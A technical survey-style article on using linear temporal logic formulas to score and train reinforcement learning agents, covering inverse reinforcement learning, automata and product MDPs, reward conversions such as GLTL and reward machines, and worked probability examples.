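# Temporal logic specifications as success criteria for reinforcement learning agents, and their use with inferred reward functions

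## How a temporal formula scores a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total large. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot reaches the goal and touches no obstacle on the way". Computer scientists have long used it to state what a program must do, and an LTL formula can also serve as the success criterion for a learning agent. The agent's score is the probability that its behaviour satisfies the formula, which one can compute regardless of the reward used in training.

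Such a criterion is appealing because rewards are hard to design. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that much of what designers want from an agent is qualitative, and a carelessly designed reward can lead to behaviour nobody wanted. One way to avoid designing the reward by hand is to infer it from demonstrations by someone who does the task well. Since 2017, researchers have combined the two approaches by using a formula to state the task and demonstrations to supply what the formula leaves out.

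### Rewards, and rewards inferred from behaviour

The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached s.

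A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and running it produces a trajectory: a state, an action, the next state, and so on. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) distinguishes memoryless policies, which use only the current state, from policies that also use the time step and policies that use the whole history of the run. In the example below, memory roughly doubles the agent's chance of success. A policy may also be stochastic, giving a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

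The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts for 0.64. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return, and for rewards of this form there is always an optimal policy that is memoryless.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. People rarely behave optimally, so many later methods assume something weaker. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard models of the demonstrator: optimality, causal entropy maximisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability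 proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), so bad actions are rare but possible. Here Q(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking a in s, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions.

Whichever model one picks, many reward functions usually explain the same demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator in a corridor always walks right, to a door at the right-hand end. A reward of 1 at the door explains this, but so does a reward of 5 at the door, a penalty of 1 for every step before the door, or a reward of 1 for standing at the right-hand end whether or not there is a door. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this the "degeneracy" of the problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to three causes: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal,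 rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the same behaviour can be optimal under two substantively different rewards.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, although demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) belongs to a line of research that describes the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations instead of looking for a single one.

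How much the ambiguity matters depends on where the agent will use the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the standard models, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment that produced the demonstrations, but that the reward is not guaranteed to transfer safely to a new one. If the door in the corridor moves to the left-hand end, for example, "reward at the door" and "reward at the right-hand end" require opposite behaviour, though no demonstration in the old corridor could have distinguished them. Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function in the model of the demonstrator can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. An agent can therefore collect nearly all of its inferred reward and still fail at the task, so detecting failure requires some other measure of success.

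### What a formula means

LTL formulas refer to basic facts, such as "goal" or "obstacle". A labelling function L connects these facts to the MDP by listing, for each state, the facts that are true in it. A trajectory then turns into a sequence of label sets, and the formula is true or false of that sequence. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next position.
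- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position. This is shorthand for "true U φ".
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position. This is shorthand for "not F not φ".

Many textbook tasks translate directly into temporal formulas, and *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) covers several of them. Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill becomes F top, and balancing a pole becomes G not fallen. The formula for a taxi that must collect a passenger and then deliver the passenger is F (collected and F delivered), where the inner F applies from the moment of collection.

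A trajectory satisfies the formula (not obstacle) U goal if "goal" holds at some position and "not obstacle" holds at every position before it. A trajectory of three states labeled nothing, nothing, goal satisfies the formula, because "goal" holds at the third position and neither earlier state is labeled "obstacle". A trajectory labeled nothing, obstacle, goal violates it, because the obstacle at the second position comes before the goal at the third, and it would also come before a goal at any later position.

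In both cases three states were enough to settle the matter. The second trajectory is a failure however it continues. The first is a success however it continues, and this includes continuations in which the robot drives into an obstacle right after the goal. (Someone who also wants to rule that out needs a different formula.)

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite beginning of a sequence a good prefix if it guarantees that the formula is satisfied, however the sequence continues. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. F goal and (not obstacle) U goal are both co-safe. G not obstacle is not co-safe, because the agent could still hit an obstacle after any finite number of safe steps. For this reason, the commonly used "syntactically co-safe" fragment of LTL leaves out G, the "always" operator, as *Topological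 Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) notes.

In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017) chose the co-safe class of LTL because demonstrations are finite, while LTL formulas are generally evaluated over infinite sequences. Their examples include "reach the goal without running into obstacles" and "grab object 1 first and then grab object 2".

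Despite this restriction, a formula like G not obstacle can still be scored. Its negation, F obstacle, is co-safe, so one can compute the probability of hitting an obstacle and subtract it from 1. Formulas about behaviour that must recur forever, such as G F goal ("visit the goal again and again"), cannot be scored this way because they need automata that accept or reject infinite runs.

### From the formula to an automaton

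The rest of the method is easiest to follow on one small case. A robot starts in the middle of three cells. A key lies in the left cell, and the right cell has a door. Entering the door's cell ends the run. Every move also has a probability of 0.1 of dropping the robot into a pit, which ends the run too. The robot should fetch the key and then leave by the door:

(not pit and not door) U (key and (not pit U door))

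The inner part, not pit U door, means that the robot reaches the door without falling into a pit. The whole formula means that the robot reaches the key without first meeting a pit or the door, and from there reaches the door without falling into a pit.

Scoring a policy requires tracking, step by step, how much of the formula remains to be satisfied. Kupferman and Vardi's construction of automata uses a rule that splits "until" into the present and the future: φ U ψ holds now exactly if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next position. To track what remains, one applies this rule to the whole formula, one label at a time.

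- If the robot is in the middle cell, with no label, there is no key yet and nothing has gone wrong. What remains is the whole formula again.
- If the label is "pit" or "door", both options in the rule fail. Nothing can make the formula true any more.
- If the label is "key", the inner part becomes the remaining task: not pit U door. (Strictly, the rule also leaves open the option of satisfying the whole formula later on, but any run that does so satisfies not pit U door as well, so the option adds nothing.)

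From "not pit U door" the same rule gives success on "door", failure on "pit", and no change otherwise. That makes four distinct situations, and they are the states of a deterministic finite automaton:

| State | no label | key | door | pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key yet | no key yet | has key | failed | failed |
| has key | has key | has key | succeeded | failed |
| succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
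| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

"Succeeded" is the accepting state. It is absorbing, meaning that the automaton never leaves it, because a good prefix stays good whatever follows.

Software does this translation automatically. The automaton is tiny here, but Kupferman and Vardi proved that an automaton which recognises every decisive prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Task formulas for robots seldom resemble their worst-case example, which requires a string of n bits to repeat some earlier string of n bits. An automaton for that example has to keep track of which of the 2ⁿ possible strings have already occurred, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of these strings.

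### The product MDP

The product MDP combines the MDP, which describes the environment, with the automaton, which records progress on the task. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. In Wen and colleagues' definition, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the environment's transition probability T(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the labels of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. Because the automaton is deterministic, every trajectory of the environment corresponds to exactly one trajectory of the product, with the same probability.

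Pairing three cells and a pit with four automaton states makes sixteen combinations, but the robot can reach only six of them. The purpose of the pairing is to distinguish two of those six, (middle, no key yet) and (middle, has key), which were one state in the original MDP.

The product turns a question about the order and history of events into one about reaching a state. *Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) states that finding a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying a co-safe formula amounts to finding one that maximises the probability of reaching an accepting state of the product. A deterministic memoryless policy on the product is always sufficient for such reachability problems. In the original environment, the same policy needs a small memory, which *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) describes as one mode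 for each state of the automaton.

### The equation for the score

Fix a policy π, and write V(s, q) for the probability that a run from (s, q) ends up satisfying the formula. Three conditions determine it:

- V(s, q) = 1 if q is an accepting state.
- V(s, q) = 0 if the policy has no path from (s, q) to an accepting state.
- Otherwise V(s, q) is the average of V over the next states: the sum, over all actions a and next states s′, of π(a | s, q) · T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, q′), where q′ is the automaton's next state.

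The policy's satisfaction probability is the value of V at the starting state, or the average of V over the starting states if there are several.

The condition that V = 0 wherever success is impossible ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. Without it, if the policy stays in one state forever without finishing the task, the averaging rule for that state becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. An equivalent method, which Wen and colleagues also describe, starts with V = 1 in accepting states and V = 0 everywhere else, then applies the averaging rule repeatedly. The values rise towards the true probabilities.

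Replacing the average over actions with the maximum finds the best possible policy instead of scoring a given one. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes in detail both this version and the graph search that finds the states where success is impossible.

### The key and the door, worked out

With the automaton's memory, the robot's best policy is to go left without the key and right with it. Solving the equation backwards from the last move gives the policy's score. At (middle, has key), one move remains, and the robot survives it with probability 0.9, so V = 0.9. At (left, has key), the robot must first get back to the middle, so V = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At the start, V = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. No policy can do better, since every success takes at least three moves.

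A memoryless policy has to treat the middle cell the same way on every visit. If it always goes left, the robot never gets to the door, and if it always goes right, the robot arrives without the key, so both policies score 0. Only a randomised policy can score above 0, so let the policy go left from the middle with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. From the left cell it always returns to the middle.

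Write A for the probability of success from the middle with the key, and B for the same probability without it. With the key, going right succeeds with probability 0.9. Going left wastes two moves, which the robot survives with probability 0.81, and puts it back where it was:

A = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.81p·A, so A = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.81p)

Without the key, going right is a failure whether or not the robot falls into the pit. Going left and coming back, with probability 0.81, leads to the middle with the key:

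B = 0.81p·A = 0.729·p(1 − p) / (1 − 0.81p)

A large p helps the robot fetch the key but then makes it harder for the robot to leave. Setting the derivative of B to zero gives 0.81p² − 2p + 1 = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is p = (1 − √0.19) / 0.81, which is about 0.70. Substituting this into B gives about 0.354, less than half of 0.729.

This affects learning from demonstrations. In every successful demonstration by the shortest route, the robot leaves the middle cell twice, once to the left and once to the right. If a learner records only cells and actions, its data show the robot going left from that cell half the time. If it copies that, p is 0.5 and the formula for B gives 0.306, even though every demonstration succeeded. Wen and colleagues point out more generally that IRL in an ordinary MDP assumes the expert's policy is memoryless, and that this assumption fails for tasks with several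 sub-tasks.

In this example, a clock works as well as the automaton. "Left at step 0, right at step 2" also scores 0.729, because a surviving robot is always back in the middle at step 2. Xuan and Wang give a small case where a clock is not enough. From the start, one action has a 0.1 probability per attempt of reaching a place the agent must visit, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. After the visit, the agent returns to the start, where the other action takes it permanently to the final destination. A policy with memory can repeat the first action until it works and then take the second, visiting both places with probability 1. A policy based only on the current state and the time must leave at some point without any way to tell whether the visit has happened. Waiting longer reduces the risk of leaving too early but never eliminates it.

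### Computing the score in practice

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used Storm, solve these equations for models far too large to do by hand. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the current routine, in which the user supplies the MDP, a policy and a property, and Storm computes the probability that the property holds. If the property includes a satisfaction threshold λ, as in "the robot reaches the goal without a collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99", Storm returns yes or no.

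The computed probability may not be exact. The common algorithm, value iteration, applies the averaging rule repeatedly and stops when the values change by less than a chosen tolerance. Forejt and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee an answer within that tolerance of the true value. In their example, a system attempts a task repeatedly, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts over. The true probability of success solves x = 0.3 + 0.6x, so it is 0.75. Value iteration with a tolerance of 0.001 stops at about 0.7485, an error of 0.0015. That error is harmless in a corridor, but could matter if the probability of failure must be below one in a thousand.

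The alternative is sampling, which means running the policy many times and counting the successes. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping agents safe while they learn, includes the standard bound on how many runs this takes. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the bound is ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.05 needs 738 runs and an error of 0.01 needs about 18,400. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Sampling also needs a cut-off, because some runs may have neither succeeded nor failed after many steps, and these still have to be scored.

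### Two senses of "objective"

Such a score is objective in the sense that it does not depend on the reward function, since neither R nor γ appears in the equation for V. However, the construction does not ensure that the score captures what people want from the agent.

Because a temporal formula is independent of the reward, it can measure outcomes that the total reward does not show. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a neural network to order blood platelets for a simulated blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, and the reward penalised shortages five times as heavily as overfull stock. A hospital cannot work out from the total penalty how likely it is to run out. Gross therefore passed the finished policy to Storm, which calculated a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of an overfull stock. According to Gross, earlier reinforcement learning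 work on platelet stocks had judged its policies only by simulated cost.

Reward and satisfaction probability can also rank policies differently, and sometimes no choice of penalty makes the rankings agree. Littman and colleagues construct a case with two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise gets stuck in a bad state for ever. The task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the first action scores 0 and the second scores 1 − p. Suppose the reward is instead 1 at the goal, with a penalty of r for each step in a bad state and γ = 0.8. Being stuck for ever incurs five times the penalty of a single step, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. The second action therefore has an expected penalty proportional to 5p·r, against r for the first. At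 p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 gives the right choice. Once p exceeds 0.2, the second action has the larger expected penalty even though it should be preferred, and at p = 0.3 no positive penalty works.

A different kind of reward avoids the problem in that example. In the product MDP, if the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering an accepting state and there is no discounting, the expected return equals the satisfaction probability. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses this identity for plain goal-reaching tasks. With discounting, the identity can fail, and a policy that is less likely to succeed can earn a higher return. For example, with γ = 0.9, a policy that succeeds after one step with probability 0.7 earns 0.63, while one that succeeds after five steps with probability 0.9 earns only 0.53.

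The identity also fails for rewards that measure the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the expected margin by the largest possible margin to get a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. This bound can be very loose. Suppose the largest possible margin is 10. A policy that always succeeds with a margin of 1 has a satisfaction probability of 1, but the bound is only 0.1. A policy that achieves a margin of 10 in 80% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest has an expected margin of about 8, so training on the margin would favor it over the policy that always succeeds.

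*Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* rightly says that this field's guarantees hold "at least with respect to the specified model and property". The robot's 0.729 is correct if each move carries a pit risk of 0.1, the labels mark the right cells, and the formula states the right task. Someone has to choose the risk, labels and formula, and if any of them is wrong, the arithmetic can still be correct while the result doesn't reflect what people want.

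Even a correct formula misses some differences in how well a robot performs. A robot that wanders between the left and middle cells for fifty moves and then happens to leave with the key satisfies the formula as fully as one that takes three. Falling on the first move and falling a step from the door count as equal failures. In the paper that proposed adding such formulas to IRL, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement like "grasp an object without touching anything else" may not cover every property of an ideal policy, and that task descriptions are often incomplete or inaccurate in practice. Their method keeps the demonstrations for this reason.

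## From checking programs to training agents, 1977 to 2020

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic into computer science in 1977 as a language for stating what a program must do. It suits programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely, so they have no final answer to check. A typical requirement is G (request → F reply), which means that whenever a request arrives, a reply eventually follows. For programs that make random choices, one wants to know the probability that a run meets the requirement. Moshe Vardi published a method for verifying such programs automatically in 1985, and Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis analysed the complexity of the problem in 1995.

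Robotics researchers later used the same mathematics to choose a policy instead of checking a finished program. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Xu Chu Ding and others for tasks in which a robot must repeatedly return to some place while obeying further rules. The method maximises the probability of satisfying the formula while keeping down the expected cost between visits. Like other work of that period, it requires a known Markov decision process.

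### Formulas about runs that never end

The automaton for the key and the door has a "succeeded" state because a finite beginning of a run can settle that formula. No finite beginning settles G F goal ("visit the goal again and again"), so acceptance has to depend on what the automaton does infinitely often. The two most common acceptance conditions date, according to Shao, from 1966 (Büchi) and 1969 (Rabin):

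- Under a Büchi condition, some of the automaton's transitions count as accepting. The automaton accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often.
- Under a Rabin condition, there are one or more pairs, each made up of a bad set and a good set of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good transitions infinitely often.

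A deterministic Büchi automaton can handle G F goal with a single state, where the accepting transition is the one for the label "goal", but none can handle F G goal ("eventually stay at the goal for ever"). A deterministic Büchi automaton that accepted every run satisfying F G goal would have to take an accepting transition after enough consecutive "goal" steps. If the robot then left the goal for one step and returned, the automaton would have to take another accepting transition after enough further "goal" steps. Repeating this produces a run that the automaton accepts even though the robot leaves the goal infinitely often. A Rabin automaton needs just one pair for this formula, in which steps away from the goal are bad and steps at the goal are good.

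The alternative is to allow the automaton limited choice. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for F G goal starts in a waiting state and can jump at any time to a committed state. There, each step at the goal is an accepting transition, and a single step away from it means failure. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action, so the agent decides when to commit. Hahn, Perez and colleagues explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that unrestricted choice would not work because the right choice could require knowledge of future events.

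With these automata, scoring a policy is again a reachability problem. If the policy depends only on the product state, then with probability 1 a run eventually enters a group of product states that it never leaves, and it takes every transition available to it there infinitely often. Under a Büchi condition, the run succeeds if and only if that group contains an accepting transition. The satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of reaching a group with an accepting transition. The equation for V from the previous section gives this probability when V is set to 1 throughout those groups.

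To find the best policy, a program first searches the product for end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain for ever while visiting everything in the set. The program then maximises the probability of reaching an end component that meets the acceptance condition. The search requires knowing which transitions are possible, and an agent that learns by trial and error starts without that knowledge.

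### Turning the formula into a reward

Many reinforcement learning algorithms can work without a model of the environment but require a reward, so Sadigh and colleagues built one from the Rabin condition. In the product MDP, the agent receives a positive reward in good states, a negative reward in bad states and zero reward in all others. Each Rabin pair gives its own reward function, so the agent trains once per pair. A graph search then checks whether any of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1. Because the automaton's state does not affect the environment's transitions, the learner applies each observed transition to every product state that shares the same environment state.

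Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem to support this: if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then training on at least one of the pairs finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn and colleagues showed with two small counterexamples that the theorem is false.

In one of them, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. In each cell it can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p, or to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is to settle forever in either of the two cells next to the start, without ever entering the opposite corner. Going once and then resting always succeeds.

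However, the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each of the two cells, so each reward function pays for settling in only one of them. Suppose the reward is for the cell in the robot's row. If the robot lands in the other cell, it moves on. From there it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the forbidden corner with probability p. Its probability x of success satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)²·x, so x = 1 / (2 − p)

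At p = 0.5 this is only 2/3. Training on the other pair gives 1 / (1 + p), which is also 2/3 at p = 0.5. Neither training run finds the policy that always succeeds.

The other counterexample works because such rewards grow with the number of good transitions, while the formula only requires that good transitions keep occurring forever. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first takes an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of never taking one, and otherwise takes one at every step. The policies satisfy the formula with probabilities 1 and 0.5. But with a reward of 1 per accepting transition, their long-run average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximising reward selects the worse policy. This problem arises even for formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, where there are no bad transitions to penalise.

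### A reward that tracks the probability of success

To repair the method, Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no pairs to choose between. They also gave each accepting transition a small probability, 1 − ζ, of sending the run to an added final state, and rewarded the agent only for reaching that state. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions eventually reaches the final state, however far apart those transitions are, while a run that stops taking them may never reach it.

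The reward still overestimates some policies, because a run can take accepting transitions and reach the final state before it settles into failure. Hahn and colleagues proved that the overestimate is at most (1 − ζ)·f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. Suppose a policy always passes through 20 accepting transitions and then fails forever. Its true score is 0, but its probability of reaching the final state is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

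For every finite MDP there is a value of ζ above which the policy that maximises this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. That value depends on f and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, neither of which is available to a learner in an unknown environment. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but in practice a low ζ can still lead a learning algorithm to a poor policy. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with one route like the failing policy above and another that always succeeds. At low values of ζ, after 20,000 training episodes, the algorithm rated the two routes as equally good, so it mixed them evenly and succeeded only half the time.

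The method was also tested on 21 small problems, the largest with 122 states. A model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner had found. This shows the conversion can work when the state space is small enough to check exactly, but it provides little evidence about large environments.

### What discounting does to the ranking

The reward for reaching the final state is the same however long it takes, so the expected reward is the probability of reaching it. But most reinforcement learning algorithms discount future rewards, which can reverse the ranking of two policies, as the previous section showed. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the goal in 3 steps with probability 0.9 has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.656, while one that reaches it in 10 steps with probability 0.99 has 0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ =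 0.345.

A discount factor above about 0.986 gives the right order in this case. But for any fixed discount factor, a long enough delay reverses the order again. At γ = 0.99, the more reliable policy's return falls below the faster policy's return if it takes more than nine extra steps.

In 2020, Alper Kamil Bozkurt and others proposed discounting at different rates in different states. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses the same scheme. Accepting states give a small reward r and have a discount factor of 1 − r, while all other states give no reward and have a discount factor of 1 − r². With r = 0.1, each step on the way to the goal multiplies later reward by 0.99, and staying at the goal forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The two policies above now have values of 0.873 and 0.895, which puts them in the right order. A smaller r tolerates longer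 delays. At r = 0.01, the reliable policy can take about 950 extra steps before the order reverses. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes another approach and replaces the discounted sum with a long-run average.

Littman and colleagues changed the logic instead of the reward. In their geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed probability μ of expiring at every step. "Eventually goal" then means reaching the goal before the operator expires, and "always safe" means staying safe until it expires. If μ = 0.1 at each step before the goal, the two policies above satisfy the expiring version of F goal with probabilities 0.656 and 0.345. The discounted return is now the probability of satisfying a formula, but a different formula that favors reaching the goal quickly. A designer who prefers the reliable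 policy has to choose μ below about 0.014.

In exchange, GLTL tolerates small errors. A robot that must stay in a safe state forever satisfies G safe with probability 1 if its probability of slipping is exactly 0. If that probability is 0.001 per step, the robot is certain to slip eventually, so its LTL score is 0. No finite number of trials can rule out a slip probability that small. Under GLTL with μ = 0.1, a slip probability of 0.001 lowers the score only from 1 to about 0.99. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) later proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that finite data suffice to learn near-optimal policies for GLTL, which is not true of LTL in general.

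Littman and colleagues tried GLTL in a 25-cell grid. The agent had to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then reach a green cell. Blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The optimal policy went around the wall to reach red and then through it to reach green, because the formula forbids blue only until the agent reaches red. The product of the grid and the specification had 98 states.

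### Degrees of satisfaction

A reward for satisfying a formula usually comes late, and an agent that has never succeeded learns nothing from it. In 2017, Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta proposed truncated linear temporal logic, which measures the degree to which a finite run satisfies a formula. Methods of this kind calculate the degree from numerical facts, such as a robot's position. If the goal is any position within 1 metre of position 4 on a line, a robot at position x has a degree of 1 − |x − 4|, which is positive inside the goal and negative outside it. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest degree over the run, and "always" takes the smallest.

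A robot that visits positions 0, 1 and 2 scores −1 for F goal, and one that visits 0, 2 and 3.5 scores 0.5. If the first robot reaches 2.5 on its next attempt, it still fails, but its score rises to −0.5, so it can use the score to improve.

As with the margins in the previous section, maximising the expected degree can favour a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use the expected degree only for evaluation.

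They also point out that the degree depends on the whole history of a run, while standard algorithms assume the reward depends only on the current state. Their own reward comes from an automaton with a clock. In one of their tasks, a signal has to rise above 3 and then fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. After each of these excursions, it has to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 time steps. In their simulated control tasks, agents trained on the automaton's reward satisfied the formula more often, and achieved higher degrees, than agents trained on the degree itself.

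### Reward machines

In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others introduced reward machines, which still use an automaton but don't require it to come from a formula. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when the environment's labels change, and a separate reward function for each internal state. The reward can therefore depend on what has already happened in the run.

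The automaton for the key and the door becomes a reward machine if the move from "has key" to "succeeded" gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. A designer could add a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key, to help a learner that hasn't yet found the door. Subtracting the bonus when the run ends, whether at the door or in a pit, keeps it from distorting the task. Without discounting, the rewards in a successful run total 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1 and those in a failed run total 0, so the expected return still equals the satisfaction probability.

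This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a 1999 method that adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, note that the automatic shaping available for reward machines depends only on progress through the machine. A robot without the key therefore gets the same signal next to the key as at the far end of a building.

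Someone who writes a reward machine by hand, without deriving it from a formula, can again measure success only by total reward. If the machine rewards the wrong behavior, a high return will not show the error.

### The formula as judge and as training signal

A temporal logic formula can be used in reinforcement learning to train an agent or to evaluate it. Training requires converting the formula into a reward, which can go wrong in the ways described above. Evaluation only requires checking whether each run satisfies the formula, not computing the reward, so it can still reveal a bad policy caused by a faulty conversion.

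*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a formula both to train an agent and to judge its success. The paper's system, AutoSpec, translates the formula into a reward, trains a policy for each stage of the task, and estimates the probability that the policy completes its stage. If the estimate is below a threshold λ, AutoSpec tightens the formula and trains again. In one example, an agent has to pass through a middle room that contains a trap, and the tightened formula excludes the trap from the agent's target region. Every run that satisfies the tightened formula also satisfies the original, so tightening cannot make the success criterion easier to meet.

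Adalat and Belardinelli separated the training reward from the evaluation more fully. At every step, their monitors update the degree to which the specification is satisfied and give it to the agent as a reward. In a pole-balancing task, for instance, the value of the label "balanced" falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the pole tilts. They compared these monitors with monitors that reward only true-or-false satisfaction and with each environment's handwritten reward. They evaluated the agents with a separate measure of task completion, averaged over training, which was not given to the agents.

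Their results on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself up, show why task completion should be measured separately from reward. With the true-or-false monitor, the agent's reward levelled off, which is often taken as a sign that learning has finished. Yet average task completion was under 5%, compared with 95% with the graded monitor and 99% with the handwritten reward. Across 12 environments, the graded monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in 11, though often by only a point or two, and lost to it on Frozen Lake, a small grid world. The handwritten reward beat the graded monitor in nine, scoring 61% against 29% on a conveyor-belt task designed to test safety. Denser rewards from formulas therefore help most where a designer can measure progress meaningfully, and they have not made handwritten rewards obsolete.

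### Agents that follow new formulas

The methods described so far train one agent for one formula, so a small change to the task requires retraining. Since 2021, several groups have instead trained a single policy that takes the formula as an input and can attempt formulas it did not see in training. Researchers call this zero-shot instruction following.

LTL2Action (2021) rewrites the formula during the run to keep only the unfinished part, much like the automaton construction in the previous section. A neural network takes that part as input, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when nothing remains. This limits the method to co-safe formulas. DeepLTL (2025), by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate, covers all of LTL with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It lists paths through the automaton that would satisfy the formula, each as a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid.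 A trained network estimates which sequence the agent is most likely to complete from its current position, and the policy follows that sequence.

Listing every path becomes very slow for large automata. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. Their method, SemLTL, builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it. Each state carries the formula still to be satisfied, and the policy receives a numerical summary of that formula. One number in the summary roughly measures how close the formula is to being satisfied. For the formula "F red and F G yellow", this measure treats the two parts as independent true-or-false statements. Only one of the four combinations makes the whole formula true, so the value is 0.25. After the agent visits red, only F G yellow is left and the value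 rises to 0.5.

Abate and colleagues compared the three systems in a grid of randomly placed letters. The table gives average success rates on tasks with a definite end:

| Task | Automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sequences with a different letter to avoid at each stage | 233 | 0.57 | no action within 600 s | 0.99 |
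| Sequences with one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 0.12 | no action within 600 s | 0.91 |
| Reaching a goal while responding to triggers | 300 | 0.74 | no action within 600 s | 1.00 |

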